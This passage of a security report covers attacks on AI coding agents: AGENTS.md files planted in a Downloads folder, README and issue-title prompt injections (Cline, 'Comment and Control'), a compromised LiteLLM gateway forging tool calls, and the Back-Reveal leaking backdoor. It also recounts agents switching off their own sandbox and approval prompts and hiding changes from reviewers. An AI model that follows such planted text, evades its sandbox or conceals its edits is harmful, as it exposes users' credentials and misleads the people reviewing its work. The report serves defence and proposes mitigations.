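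A private registry is a company's own store of packages. If it holds only approved packages, a request for an invented name produces an error, even after an attacker has registered that name publicly. This is the strongest of these controls against invented names, as long as the network also stops agents from going to the public registry directly. A private registry that fetches any requested package from the public registry doesn't give this protection, because it will fetch the attacker's package too. The drawback of requiring approval is that someone has to review each new package, and developers will look for ways around a slow review.

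An organization can automate part of that review. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes Package Proxy, an open-source tool by Jacob Torrey of the security company Thinkst Canary. It intercepts requests from common package managers and applies the organization's rules before anything installs, so developers don't need extra software on their machines.

One useful rule is for a proxy or package manager to refuse any version published within, say, the past week, which gives registries and security companies time to find malware. Even a one-day limit would have blocked the package that Claude uploaded, which was gone after an hour, and the first installations of the Pandex packages. The limit should apply to every new version, because an attacker could publish something harmless and add the malware in an update. This also gives some protection against hijacked releases of real packages. But an attacker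 who expects models to keep inventing the same name can upload malware and wait out the limit, and the delay helps only if somebody detects the malware in the meantime.

Install-time isolation limits the damage when a bad package gets through. The agent installs software in a container or virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the computer, with no saved passwords and with network access only to the registry. This would have prevented a script like the one in the fake Clerk package from reporting back. Disabling install scripts removes one opportunity for a package to run code, though some legitimate packages need them. Neither measure is enough if the agent then runs the finished program on the developer's normal account, because the package's code also runs when the program loads it. Isolation therefore has to cover testing too, and whoever moves the program to a production server still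 has to decide whether to trust the package.

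## The instruction file planted in a Downloads folder, 2026

The agents in the Pandex experiment installed unknown packages because vendors' websites named them. In October 2026 a security company reported an install instruction in a text file in a user's Downloads folder. A coding agent working in that folder treated the file as guidance for its project and tried to install malware.

Developers write instruction files to tell coding agents how to work on a project, for example which tests to run before finishing a task. Codex and several other agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, while Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

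### The file on the customer's machine

Forever Security, which sells software that monitors AI agents, published the first account of the case, *Markdown Is the New Executable*, on 22 October. Its software had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, an npm package that researchers had already identified as malicious. The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, noticed that the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder rather than from a code repository or a dependency.

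The file was written for Codex. It was about 13 KB long, and most of it read like ordinary engineering guidelines. A section near the end presented installing the function-color package as part of setting up tools for the user's task. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Marc David (2026) reports that function-color was a wrapper around a downloader and part of a campaign that delivers malware to Windows systems. But the planted file relied on a macOS program launcher, so it is unclear how much damage the package could have done on the computer it targeted.

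Forever Security says it blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. Nobody knew how the file got into the folder. According to the full title of the company's report, attackers are dropping such files from the web. Weizman and Samet showed that a website can do this, but they didn't observe it happening to the customer. The file could also have come from an unpacked archive or a deliberate download. The table separates what the company found from what its researchers reproduced.

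| Step | On the customer's machine | In the researchers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file reaches the Downloads folder | Route unknown | A web page saved it without asking |
| The agent follows the file | An agent tried to install function-color | Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts |
| The package runs | Monitoring software blocked it first | The real package ran once, and a harmless stand-in ran in most tests |
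| Claude Code leaks a login token | No such file found | About half of attempts, using a file the researchers wrote |

### From a website to the Downloads folder

A web page can start a download by itself and choose the file's name and contents. Marc David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the researchers' demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file to Downloads without asking by default, though they show a notification. Brave asked for approval first. An attentive user might notice the unrequested file, but sometimes no user is watching. Forever Security says that in about a quarter of its customers' agent sessions, the agent opens a real browser.

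Unrequested downloads used to be mostly harmless because operating systems won't run a program from the internet until the user approves it. Weizman and Samet point out that this protection doesn't cover a plain text file.

The attack still requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or work on a file they have just saved. About half of Forever Security's customers run agents there, but these customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all developers do. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions from Downloads on these customers' machines. This count confirms that the practice occurs, but doesn't show what share of sessions start there.

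A planted file can also affect work in subfolders. KIberblick points out that Claude Code looks for instruction files in every folder above the one where it starts. If a developer unpacks a project inside Downloads and opens the agent in the project's folder, the agent may load the planted file from Downloads.

### Why an agent gives the file so much weight

An agent's software treats an instruction file differently from a web page or an email, loading it at the start as guidance from whoever is in charge of the project. According to OpenAI's documentation, which Marc David cites, Codex reads these files before doing any work. If it can't find the top folder of a project, it checks the folder it is in. An agent started in Downloads therefore looks for project guidance there, even though Downloads isn't a project.

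The failure was that nothing checked who had written AGENTS.md, a file that is meant to contain instructions. In the Bing Chat and support-desk attacks, the models mistook data for instructions, but even a model that could separate the two perfectly would probably have followed this AGENTS.md file.

An instruction file also influences an agent for longer than most text. Agents replace earlier parts of long conversations with a summary, but *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that the contents of AGENTS.md survive this. The article also says that reviewers rarely check these files as closely as build system configuration, and it cites a December 2025 demonstration in which VS Code added the file's contents to every Copilot chat request.

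Some experimental evidence supports this difference in authority. In *Bad Memory*, Vaughan (2026) describes a July 2026 paper by Gadgil, Alexander, Sunku and Roesner of the University of Washington. They found that hostile text already planted in an agent's memory or instruction files succeeded where injection from outside failed.

### How Codex made the change permanent

Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that the user could give Codex any task. Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The researchers say a short request to install a package is refused, so the document's length and dull tone seem to have helped the attack.

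The settings change registered a new MCP server. Codex starts a local server by running a command stored in its settings, and the attacker had included the installation in that command. Starting the server was therefore enough to run the installation, and the server didn't need to offer any tools or deceive the model.

These settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command in any project, even if the user deleted the file from Downloads. Blocking the package might not have fixed the customer's machine either. If the agent there worked in the same order as in the tests, it had already changed the settings before the monitoring software blocked the package. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* advises anyone affected to remove unfamiliar entries from the settings by hand and replace their login tokens.

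Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that here blocked network access. It got around this because it could start a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts switched off. KIberblick quotes the researchers as saying that the model itself wrote the option that disabled them, while Marc David says that the instruction came from the file. Both may be true if the file described the step and the model composed the command.

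### A different attack on Claude Code

Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md to see whether other agents had the same weakness. In it, they asked Claude Code to make a small change to the project's settings, which they described as connecting to the company's internal gateway. The change sent the agent's requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's.

Each request carried the user's login token. KIberblick reports that the researchers used a captured token with Anthropic's real service, which treated them as the user. They took over the account without running any malicious code. Their server could also respond in place of the model, so in the next session it could send its own tool calls, including commands to run on the user's machine.

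Claude Code made the settings change in about half of the tests, and in about a fifth the researchers got it to run their code within the same session. Markovic reports that they found Claude much harder to fool than Codex, and that it normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses one that looks wrong. The two agents' headline rates don't measure this difference well because the researchers gave them files with different goals. Codex had to run an installation command, whereas Claude Code only had to edit one setting.

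### What a folder-trust prompt establishes

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder. Claude Code shows a warning when a folder contains certain configuration files, and the user has to confirm that they trust the folder.

A yes shows that somebody was willing, at that moment, to let the agent work in the folder, but not who wrote the files or whether the user read them. As Markovic explains, Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked in it, so the same yes also covers a file that a website saves there next week.

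This is reasonable for a folder that only its owner changes. But Downloads changes whenever the browser saves something, and an ordinary project folder changes when the developer fetches a colleague's work. A prompt tied to the instruction file would protect the user better than one tied to the folder. The agent could store a fingerprint of each approved file and ask again when a new one appears or an old one changes. The user would still have to read the file, and few people will read 13 KB of engineering guidelines carefully.

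Forever Security argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public response from either company as of 2 November. Both companies already advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Following that advice would have kept this file out of the session unless the project was inside Downloads.

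No single line of faulty code caused the attack, but the vendors bear more responsibility than the argument implies. They could make their agents ignore instruction files in Downloads. On Windows and macOS, browsers normally label downloaded files so that the operating system can warn about programs from the internet. An agent could check for the same label before it obeys a text file. Vendors could also stop agents from changing their own settings without a person's approval, and Microsoft has already treated a failure of this kind as a vulnerability.

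### Settings files that an agent can write to

The Microsoft case is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot that the company patched in August 2025. Copilot's agent could edit a project's files without asking, but it needed the user's approval to run commands. One of those files held the editor's settings for the project, including a setting that turned off the approval requirement. Hostile text in a source file or web page could therefore make the agent change this setting and then run the attacker's command.

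Permission to edit files can be as risky as permission to run commands when another program will act on the edited file. In the Codex attack, a line in a settings file became a command at the next launch, and in the Claude Code attack, one sent the login token to a stranger. Ordinary code has to block such edits unless a person approves them in a window the agent can't operate.

Attackers also plant settings files that work without a model. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file in a folder made to look like a coding exercise. The file was designed to download and run hidden code on a developer's machine once the folder was opened in an editor. Security engines failed to detect it for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a group it was already tracking. A warning before an editor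 or agent loads a stranger's configuration would therefore be useful, and vendors have been fixing related flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had released three patches in six months for injection through configuration files.

### NVIDIA's test with a compromised dependency

A file can also reach a project folder through one of the packages the project uses. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from April 2026, describes a test of this by its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team wrote a malicious library for the programming language Go and added it to a tiny program that printed a greeting. They then asked Codex to change the greeting.

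During the task, Codex ran the program, and the library's code ran with it. The library checked whether it was inside a Codex environment and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project. Codex followed this file, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving the delay out of the pull request description. In a code comment, it also asked any AI summarising the code not to mention the delay. The summary the reviewer saw mentioned only the new greeting.

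The attack was poorly disguised. The planted file contained an instruction for Codex to ignore the user's request, and anyone who ran the resulting program would have waited five minutes and then seen the old greeting. The delay was also visible to anyone who read the changed lines instead of the summary. A more careful attacker would let the agent do what the user asked and add something less obvious, but NVIDIA didn't test that.

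### OpenAI's reply

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency and whether a reviewer would see the change anyway. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the risk that attackers already posed with a compromised dependency and existing model APIs, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls OpenAI's conclusion "a fair assessment".

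OpenAI has a good case regarding the test as NVIDIA ran it. The attacker's code was already running in the build environment. The library was also part of the finished program, so it could have caused the delay wherever the program ran, without involving Codex. It could also have edited the source files, and with an internet connection, malicious code could use a language model to tailor the edit to each project.

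The argument is weaker for a library that developers use only for testing. Such a library never reaches the company's customers, but a change it causes the agent to make might. The change also stays in the source code after the company finds and removes the malicious library. The library could make the same edit directly, but the developer might wonder where an unexplained change came from. The agent's edit arrives with a plausible description, in a pull request the developer asked for.

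An agent may also have access that the build process lacks, for example to other projects or to a company's work-tracking system. A hostile library could then use the agent as a confused deputy. The comparison with model APIs also depends on the setup. NVIDIA had turned off internet access during the agent's task, so code running then would have had trouble contacting an outside model, but it could use the agent's model by writing a text file.

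OpenAI's reply doesn't cover the Downloads case, because it relies on the fact that NVIDIA's attacker could already run code before writing the instructions. A website that saves a text file can't run anything on the user's machine unless the agent gives it that ability. The risk from a planted instruction file is therefore comparable to the risk from a compromised dependency only when the attacker needs a compromised dependency to plant the file.

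NVIDIA recommends fixing the exact versions of dependencies, limiting which files an agent can read and write, and using security software to protect instruction files from unexpected changes. Limiting which files the agent can write would have prevented the settings changes in the Codex and Claude Code attacks. It wouldn't have stopped the library in NVIDIA's own test, which wrote the instruction file directly, so the protection for these files has to apply to every program on the machine.

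### "Friendly Fire": ordinary documentation

Protecting instruction files and settings would leave the rest of a project's text unprotected. On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, published an attack called "Friendly Fire". It used a README, the introductory document that nearly every software project has.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes how the attack worked. A developer asks Claude Code or Codex to check someone else's open-source library for vulnerabilities. The library's README mentions a script as a normal part of the project's security checks. The agent concludes that running the script is part of the task and runs it, which starts a hidden malicious program.

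The agents were in a mode that runs commands without asking if they pass an automatic safety check. The script appeared to run familiar security tools, and the project contained harmless source code that seemed to match the hidden program. Both gave the check some basis for approving the command. The attack worked on Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. It needed no tool server, configuration file or change to either product's standard installation.

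The Hacker News notes that a README doesn't trigger Claude Code's folder-trust warning. A README also has no special authority as an instruction file, but the agent still used it to find out how to test the project, as a person would. A warning for every README would be useless, since developers would see one in almost every project they opened.

The AI Now Institute objects that Anthropic and OpenAI promote their agents for this kind of security work, which gives the agents access that an attacker can exploit. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that the finding doesn't rule out AI for defence. Mahammadli blames a setup in which one process reads untrusted code, runs commands and has access to a sensitive machine, with only a classifier protecting the machine. This seems the better reading of the experiment, because isolating the agent, as with package installation,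 would leave the attacker much less to gain even if the hidden program ran.

Mahammadli also says that more advanced models sometimes detected inconsistencies in the project but ran the program anyway. Similarly, Claude Code dismissed its guard model's warning in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

In "Friendly Fire", a developer chose the library and started the review. Some companies no longer require a developer to do this and run agents that start automatically whenever a stranger posts in their repositories.

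## Coding agents in build pipelines: Cline and "Comment and Control"

A build pipeline is the automation that turns source code into a released program. On GitHub, developers write workflows, which are files listing jobs to run at a set time or when something happens in the repository, such as a new pull request. A runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, carries out each job. One job might test the code, and another might package it and upload it to a registry such as npm.

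The runner needs credentials for this work. According to Microsoft (2026), these may include a GitHub token for the repository, logins for cloud services, publishing tokens for package registries and keys for other companies' APIs. A publishing token is especially valuable to an attacker because it lets them send an update to everyone who uses the program.

### Agents that a stranger can start

Pipelines used to run only fixed scripts, but many now run agents too. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes triage agents that sort new issues (bug reports and requests), review agents that comment on pull requests, and agents that have access to a command line and often to the job's secrets. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public project. If a new issue starts the agent, a stranger can decide when it runs and write part of what it reads, whereas the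 EchoLeak attacker had to wait for an employee to ask Copilot a question.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from someone else's copy of the project. Some projects override this default, and jobs started by an issue can receive secrets even without an override. A pull request can also include its own configuration file, and *GitInject* (2026) reports that an agent may load that file as trusted guidance, much like the AGENTS.md file in Downloads.

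Microsoft has seen injection attempts against agents from several vendors in public repositories. In one attempt, someone used a copy of a large documentation project whose agent could read files and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a feature request made the agent add hidden code to a page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which attacks worked.

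### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

Cline, one of the coding agents that Xie and colleagues tested, is an open-source project with a public repository. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started Claude whenever somebody opened an issue. The workflow put the issue's title straight into the prompt. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run commands on the runner.

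The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes his test on a copy of the repository, using an issue whose title presented installing a package as a routine step. Claude installed the package in every attempt, and the package's install script ran Khan's code before Claude could inspect it.

This didn't immediately give an attacker much. The triage job's only directly exposed secret was a key for Anthropic's API, and its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The publishing tokens were in another job, which released a new test version every night.

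The two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that jobs don't download the same packages each time. Any workflow on the project's main branch can write to this cache, even one that doesn't need it. Code running in the triage job could force GitHub to discard the legitimate files and then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for npm and for two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension.

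Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January and followed up three times, but got no reply beyond a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline later told Khan that its slow response had been unacceptable.

By then someone else had tried the attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports that Khan's test copy had been public on GitHub. On 28 January an unknown account opened an issue in Cline's real repository with a title adapted from those tests, then closed it about five minutes later. Khan also found unusual failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the cache.

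On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working Cline tokens for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing tokens. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token, and the npm page they used to check the deletion didn't list the exposed one.

### The unauthorised release

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was identical to the previous version, and the only functional change to the package was an added install script that put OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the token, so the unauthorised version was available for about eight hours.

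*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though as with postmark-mcp, this isn't the number of users. StepSecurity, which published the article, flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because it lacked the cryptographic proof of origin that earlier versions had.

Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run commands, read files and stay active in the background. But Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact as low, since OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Plate's assessment fits this release better. Cline also says no user data was accessed or stolen. Still, the publisher could have used the same token to distribute malware, and users were lucky that this didn't happen.

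Bargury thinks the person was probably a bug hunter. The account behind the January issue had also tested a repository that New Relic, a software company, had set up for such research. Bargury attributes both the January attack and the February release to this account with high confidence, but nobody has publicly identified its owner. In its post-mortem, Cline confirms the vulnerability and the use of the exposed token but doesn't say who took the token.

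The extension was a much bigger target, with a reported five million installations, many of which update automatically. The same attack could have exposed its publishing tokens until Cline replaced them on 9 February. Cline checked every release since it introduced the workflow and found no other unauthorised ones.

### "Comment and Control"

Cline had given its triage agent far more power than sorting issues required, but agents that vendors had built for GitHub could leak secrets too. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", named after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hijacked machines. The instructions arrive through GitHub and the agent posts the stolen credentials there, so the attacker doesn't need such a server. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped extend the attack beyond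 the first product.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and a copy of Guan's own account, ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), give these details:

| Agent | Where the hostile text was | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Rated it critical, paid $100, blocked one command and updated its documentation |
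| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | Paid $1,337 and added warnings to the system message |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | First dismissed it as a known issue, then paid $500 and called it an architectural limitation |

The Copilot attack required the victim, who saw only a harmless request, as in the Azure DevOps attack, to assign the issue to the agent. Copilot had three defences that the other two agents lacked: a filter that removed secrets from the command line's environment, a scanner for credentials in outgoing code, and a network firewall. The filter didn't cover every process on the machine, and the scanner missed credentials in an altered form. The firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, and the attacker needed no other network access.

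Guan objects that the fixes left the agents with too much power. Google's warnings didn't change which tools Gemini could use. Anthropic blocked one command instead of allowing only those that a review requires, and Guan says other commands could still reveal the same information, though Guan didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. Anthropic replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit is reasonable for a project that runs the action only on colleagues' work, but many projects will want to run it on code from strangers, because that is where a security review is most useful.

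On 29 April, Microsoft reported another example of the problem Guan described. Claude Code Action, the Anthropic product that Cline had used, could leak its API key. Anthropic had isolated the command-running tool and removed secrets from its environment, but the file-reading tool ran outside that isolation. Microsoft's hostile text also got the model to alter the key in its output, which bypassed both the model's refusal and GitHub's scanner. Anthropic blocked access to the files involved on 5 May.

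The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticises the three vendors for publishing neither advisories nor CVE numbers for Guan's findings, so a vulnerability scanner would not warn a project that had pinned its agent to an older version. None of these accounts names a victim of "Comment and Control", but victims would be hard to notice because the vendors hadn't told anyone what to look for.

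### Two flaws in the agents themselves

The vendors did publish advisories for two flaws that Elad Meged of Novee Security discussed at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Witts (2026) reports that Meged had stolen secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the products' default configurations. The risk was therefore not limited to careless customers like Cline. SC Media reports that the Codex weakness involved a workflow for finding duplicate issues.

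The Gemini CLI flaw, CVE-2026-12537, came from how the program handled folder trust. A pipeline has no user to answer a trust prompt, so the program trusted the folder automatically and loaded its configuration, according to the copy of Google's advisory in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*. A stranger whose pull request supplied that configuration could control how the program started. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that an attacker's code could run on the host before the sandbox started, so the sandbox offered no protection.

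Google now requires the workflow's owner to declare a folder trusted. Like a folder-trust prompt, this declaration doesn't show who wrote the files, and a setting that marks every pull request as trusted would bring back much of the original risk. According to the advisory text on Miggo, Google's GitHub action uses the latest version by default, but projects pinned to an older version need to be upgraded manually.

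The Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-54316, gave an agent that had already read hostile text a way to send data out. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user, because Anthropic had approved the whole domain, including repositories that attackers could create. The site counts downloads, so an agent's requests for files in an attacker's repository could reveal information to the attacker. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity (6.0 out of 10) and lists versions before 2.1.163 as affected.

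Copilot's firewall had the same weakness. Both products restricted the agent to reputable sites, but GitHub and Hugging Face host content from anyone who signs up. An approved list protects secrets only if attackers can't receive data through the listed sites.

### Where a different setup would have stopped the attack

The Cline attack depended on several separate decisions, and changing any one of them would have blocked this particular route.

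| Step in the attack | Change that would have broken it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts the agent | A maintainer approves each run | The maintainer may miss hidden text |
| The agent runs the stranger's code | The triage agent can only read and label issues | It may still apply wrong labels |
| Altered files reach the nightly job | Publishing jobs don't use the shared cache | Other shared files could carry the attack |
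| The nightly job exposes tokens that can publish the main product | Test releases use separate accounts and package names | People who install test releases are still exposed |
| The stolen token still works weeks later | Each release uses a short-lived credential, and old tokens no longer work | Code inside the publishing job can misuse the credential while it lasts |

The table omits read-only GitHub tokens because Cline's triage job already had a nearly read-only one. The token limited what the job could do through GitHub's API, but the attack went through the cache. Read-only tokens still help against attacks like "Comment and Control", where the agent can reveal its token and the attacker gains that token's permissions.

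Approval also has to cover every way of publishing. Cline told Khan that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval, but the person with the stolen token published directly to npm, which accepted the token without that approval. Earlier versions of the command-line tool had used trusted publishing, in which npm verifies the workflow that produced a release and no long-lived token is needed, but the old token still worked. Plate therefore advises maintainers to turn on trusted publishing and also disable publishing with traditional tokens, which Cline has since done.

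Even with short-lived credentials, an altered cache that reached the nightly job could have let the attacker's code publish a release during the job, possibly with valid proof of origin. Cline now keeps caches out of every workflow that handles publishing credentials, which removes that route.

Separating reading and publishing into two jobs helps only if the first job can't pass the attacker's words to the second. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguishes attacks in which text hijacks the agent directly from those in which text reaches a later script through the agent's output. The second kind can occur even if the agent has no tools. For a triage agent, the next job could accept only labels from a fixed list. A free-text summary is riskier, particularly if a script inserts it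 into a command.

Microsoft recommends a broader rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", which says a workflow shouldn't combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Cline's triage workflow had all three. The rule widens Willison's lethal trifecta to cover harmful changes as well as leaks.

A triage agent has to read strangers' text and post labels, so under the rule it shouldn't have access to any secrets, but its software needs an API key to call the model. That key was among the secrets exposed in the tests of Anthropic's and Google's agents. The workflow's owner can keep the key out of reach of the agent's tools by storing it in a separate program that forwards requests to the model. Microsoft also advises using a separate key for each workflow and setting alerts for unusual use, so that the owner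 can notice a theft and cancel the stolen key without stopping other workflows.

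## Compromised software around the model: LiteLLM and the Claude Code extension

Keeping the model's API key in a separate program protects the key from a hijacked agent, but that program then handles everything the agent and the model send each other. An attacker who controls the program, or an editor extension that runs beside an agent on a developer's machine, doesn't need to deceive the model. In 2026 attackers tampered with both kinds of software.

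### What a gateway holds

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway, a server that relays requests to many companies' models. Applications send it all their requests in a common format, and it adds the provider's key, passes each request on and returns the response. A business that uses several models therefore doesn't have to write separate code for each provider or give every application a set of keys. LiteLLM is also available as a Python library that other programs can include.

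The gateway therefore holds keys for every provider the business uses, and a thief could use them to run models at the business's expense. The traffic may be worth more to a thief than the keys, because an application resends the whole conversation at each step, and a request can contain the system message, the tool schemas, customers' emails and the results of database queries. Encryption doesn't hide any of this from the gateway, because the application's encrypted connection ends there and a separate one to the provider begins.

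### The March 2026 packages

On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, somebody published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, then a second. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the project's build pipeline. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes they used it to steal publishing credentials. They then uploaded the packages to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process, much as the person with Cline's stolen token did on npm.

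The first compromised version, 1.82.7, carried its malicious code in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 also included a start-up file that Python processes every time it runs, so any Python program in the same environment could set off the code, even if the developer had never started a gateway.

The code searched for environment variables (settings that often hold API keys), SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the release could spread to Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines many companies run their software on.

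FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, which quarantined the packages after they had been available for about 40 minutes. According to Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM asks anyone who installed or upgraded it before 16:00 to check their version.

It is less clear how many of the project's accounts the attackers controlled. At 13:03 UTC FutureSearch noted that the owner's account had closed the public GitHub report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. It concluded that the author was very likely "fully compromised". LiteLLM suspects that a maintainer's PyPI account was compromised and says nobody pushed malicious code to its main branch. Both explanations could be right, since an intruder can close a bug report without changing any code.

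Some people were at risk without having chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers use it as a dependency. Those that didn't specify a version could have fetched the malicious one automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was safe because it pins its dependencies to exact versions.

LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials and brought in Mandiant to investigate. It also compared its published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and found them clean. It paused new releases until 30 March, when it published one from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments.

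### Forging a tool call

LiteLLM describes the March code as a credential stealer, but an attacker who controls a gateway can also change the model's responses in transit. In *Breaking LiteLLM*, Obsidian Security's researchers, who call the gateway "the steering wheel for the AI agent", asked whether an attacker could hijack the response directly, without prompt injection. They found three flaws in LiteLLM that let a user with few privileges become an administrator and run code on the server.

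Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests. The gateway forwards the request, and the model responds with a tool call containing the right command. If the gateway is hostile, it can replace that command with one that downloads malware and leave the rest of the tool call unchanged. The agent's software runs whatever command it receives, because nothing in a tool call proves that the model wrote the command.

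The result then travels back through the gateway, which can replace it with a plausible test report and restore the original command in the conversation history. The model would then see the call it made, followed by a plausible result, and continue the task. The developer might notice the false command if the agent displays it, but the model would have no evidence of the change to report.

The compromised gateway writes the forged call itself, so training the model to refuse doesn't prevent the attack. Prompt filters don't catch it either, because they check the text going to the model for hostile instructions and this attack adds none. The attacker can also turn off any filter that runs on the gateway. A filter on the developer's machine could still flag the command as dangerous, but it couldn't detect that the gateway, rather than the model, had written it.

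Controls applied where a command runs still work as long as the gateway can't change them. A sandbox restricts forged and real commands alike, and a database still refuses queries that the agent's account isn't allowed to make. Model providers could also sign their responses so that the agent's software could detect changes, but this would be awkward because gateways have legitimate reasons to alter responses, such as translating them into the common format.

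### Back-Reveal: a model trained to leak

A hostile gateway adds calls that the model never made, but an attacker can also train a model to make hostile calls itself. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) builds a backdoor of this kind and calls the attack Back-Reveal. As in *Poison with Style*, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it, here as a specialist assistant for a profession.

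A user downloads the model and connects it to two common tools. One reads a memory of earlier sessions, which may hold the user's name, location and contact details. The other searches the web or fetches pages. The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary terms from the user's profession, which can appear anywhere in a question, so users supply it themselves when they ask about their work. Zhang and Pei designed triggers for livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI.

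When the trigger appears, the model makes two calls. It first reads the memory. Then, as in EchoLeak, it sends the contents to the attacker's server in a web address, here encoded and disguised as a documentation search. The server returns relevant information, which the model uses to answer the user's question.

Zhang and Pei prepared 2,500 training examples for each trigger and mixed in clean ones to preserve normal behaviour. They used three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters and tested each setup on 1,000 questions containing the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the model read the memory and then contacted the attacker's server. The success rate ranged from 94.3% for the smallest model with a one-word trigger to 98.8% for the largest with a five-word trigger. All the user data was invented, and the calls ran in a sandbox.

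The backdoor would be hard to notice by accident. On 5,000 general questions, one-word triggers set it off about 1% of the time, and longer triggers did so at most 0.3% of the time. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

The attacker's server can also try to extract more information through the text it returns. Before that text reaches the model, it may have to pass a reranker, which keeps only the most relevant search results, and then a filter for injected prompts. Zhang and Pei trained another model to hide requests for personal details in factual text, and compared its output with undisguised requests. The table gives the share of replies that got through. The last two columns each add one filter after the reranker.

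| Text returned by the attacker's server | Reranker only | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
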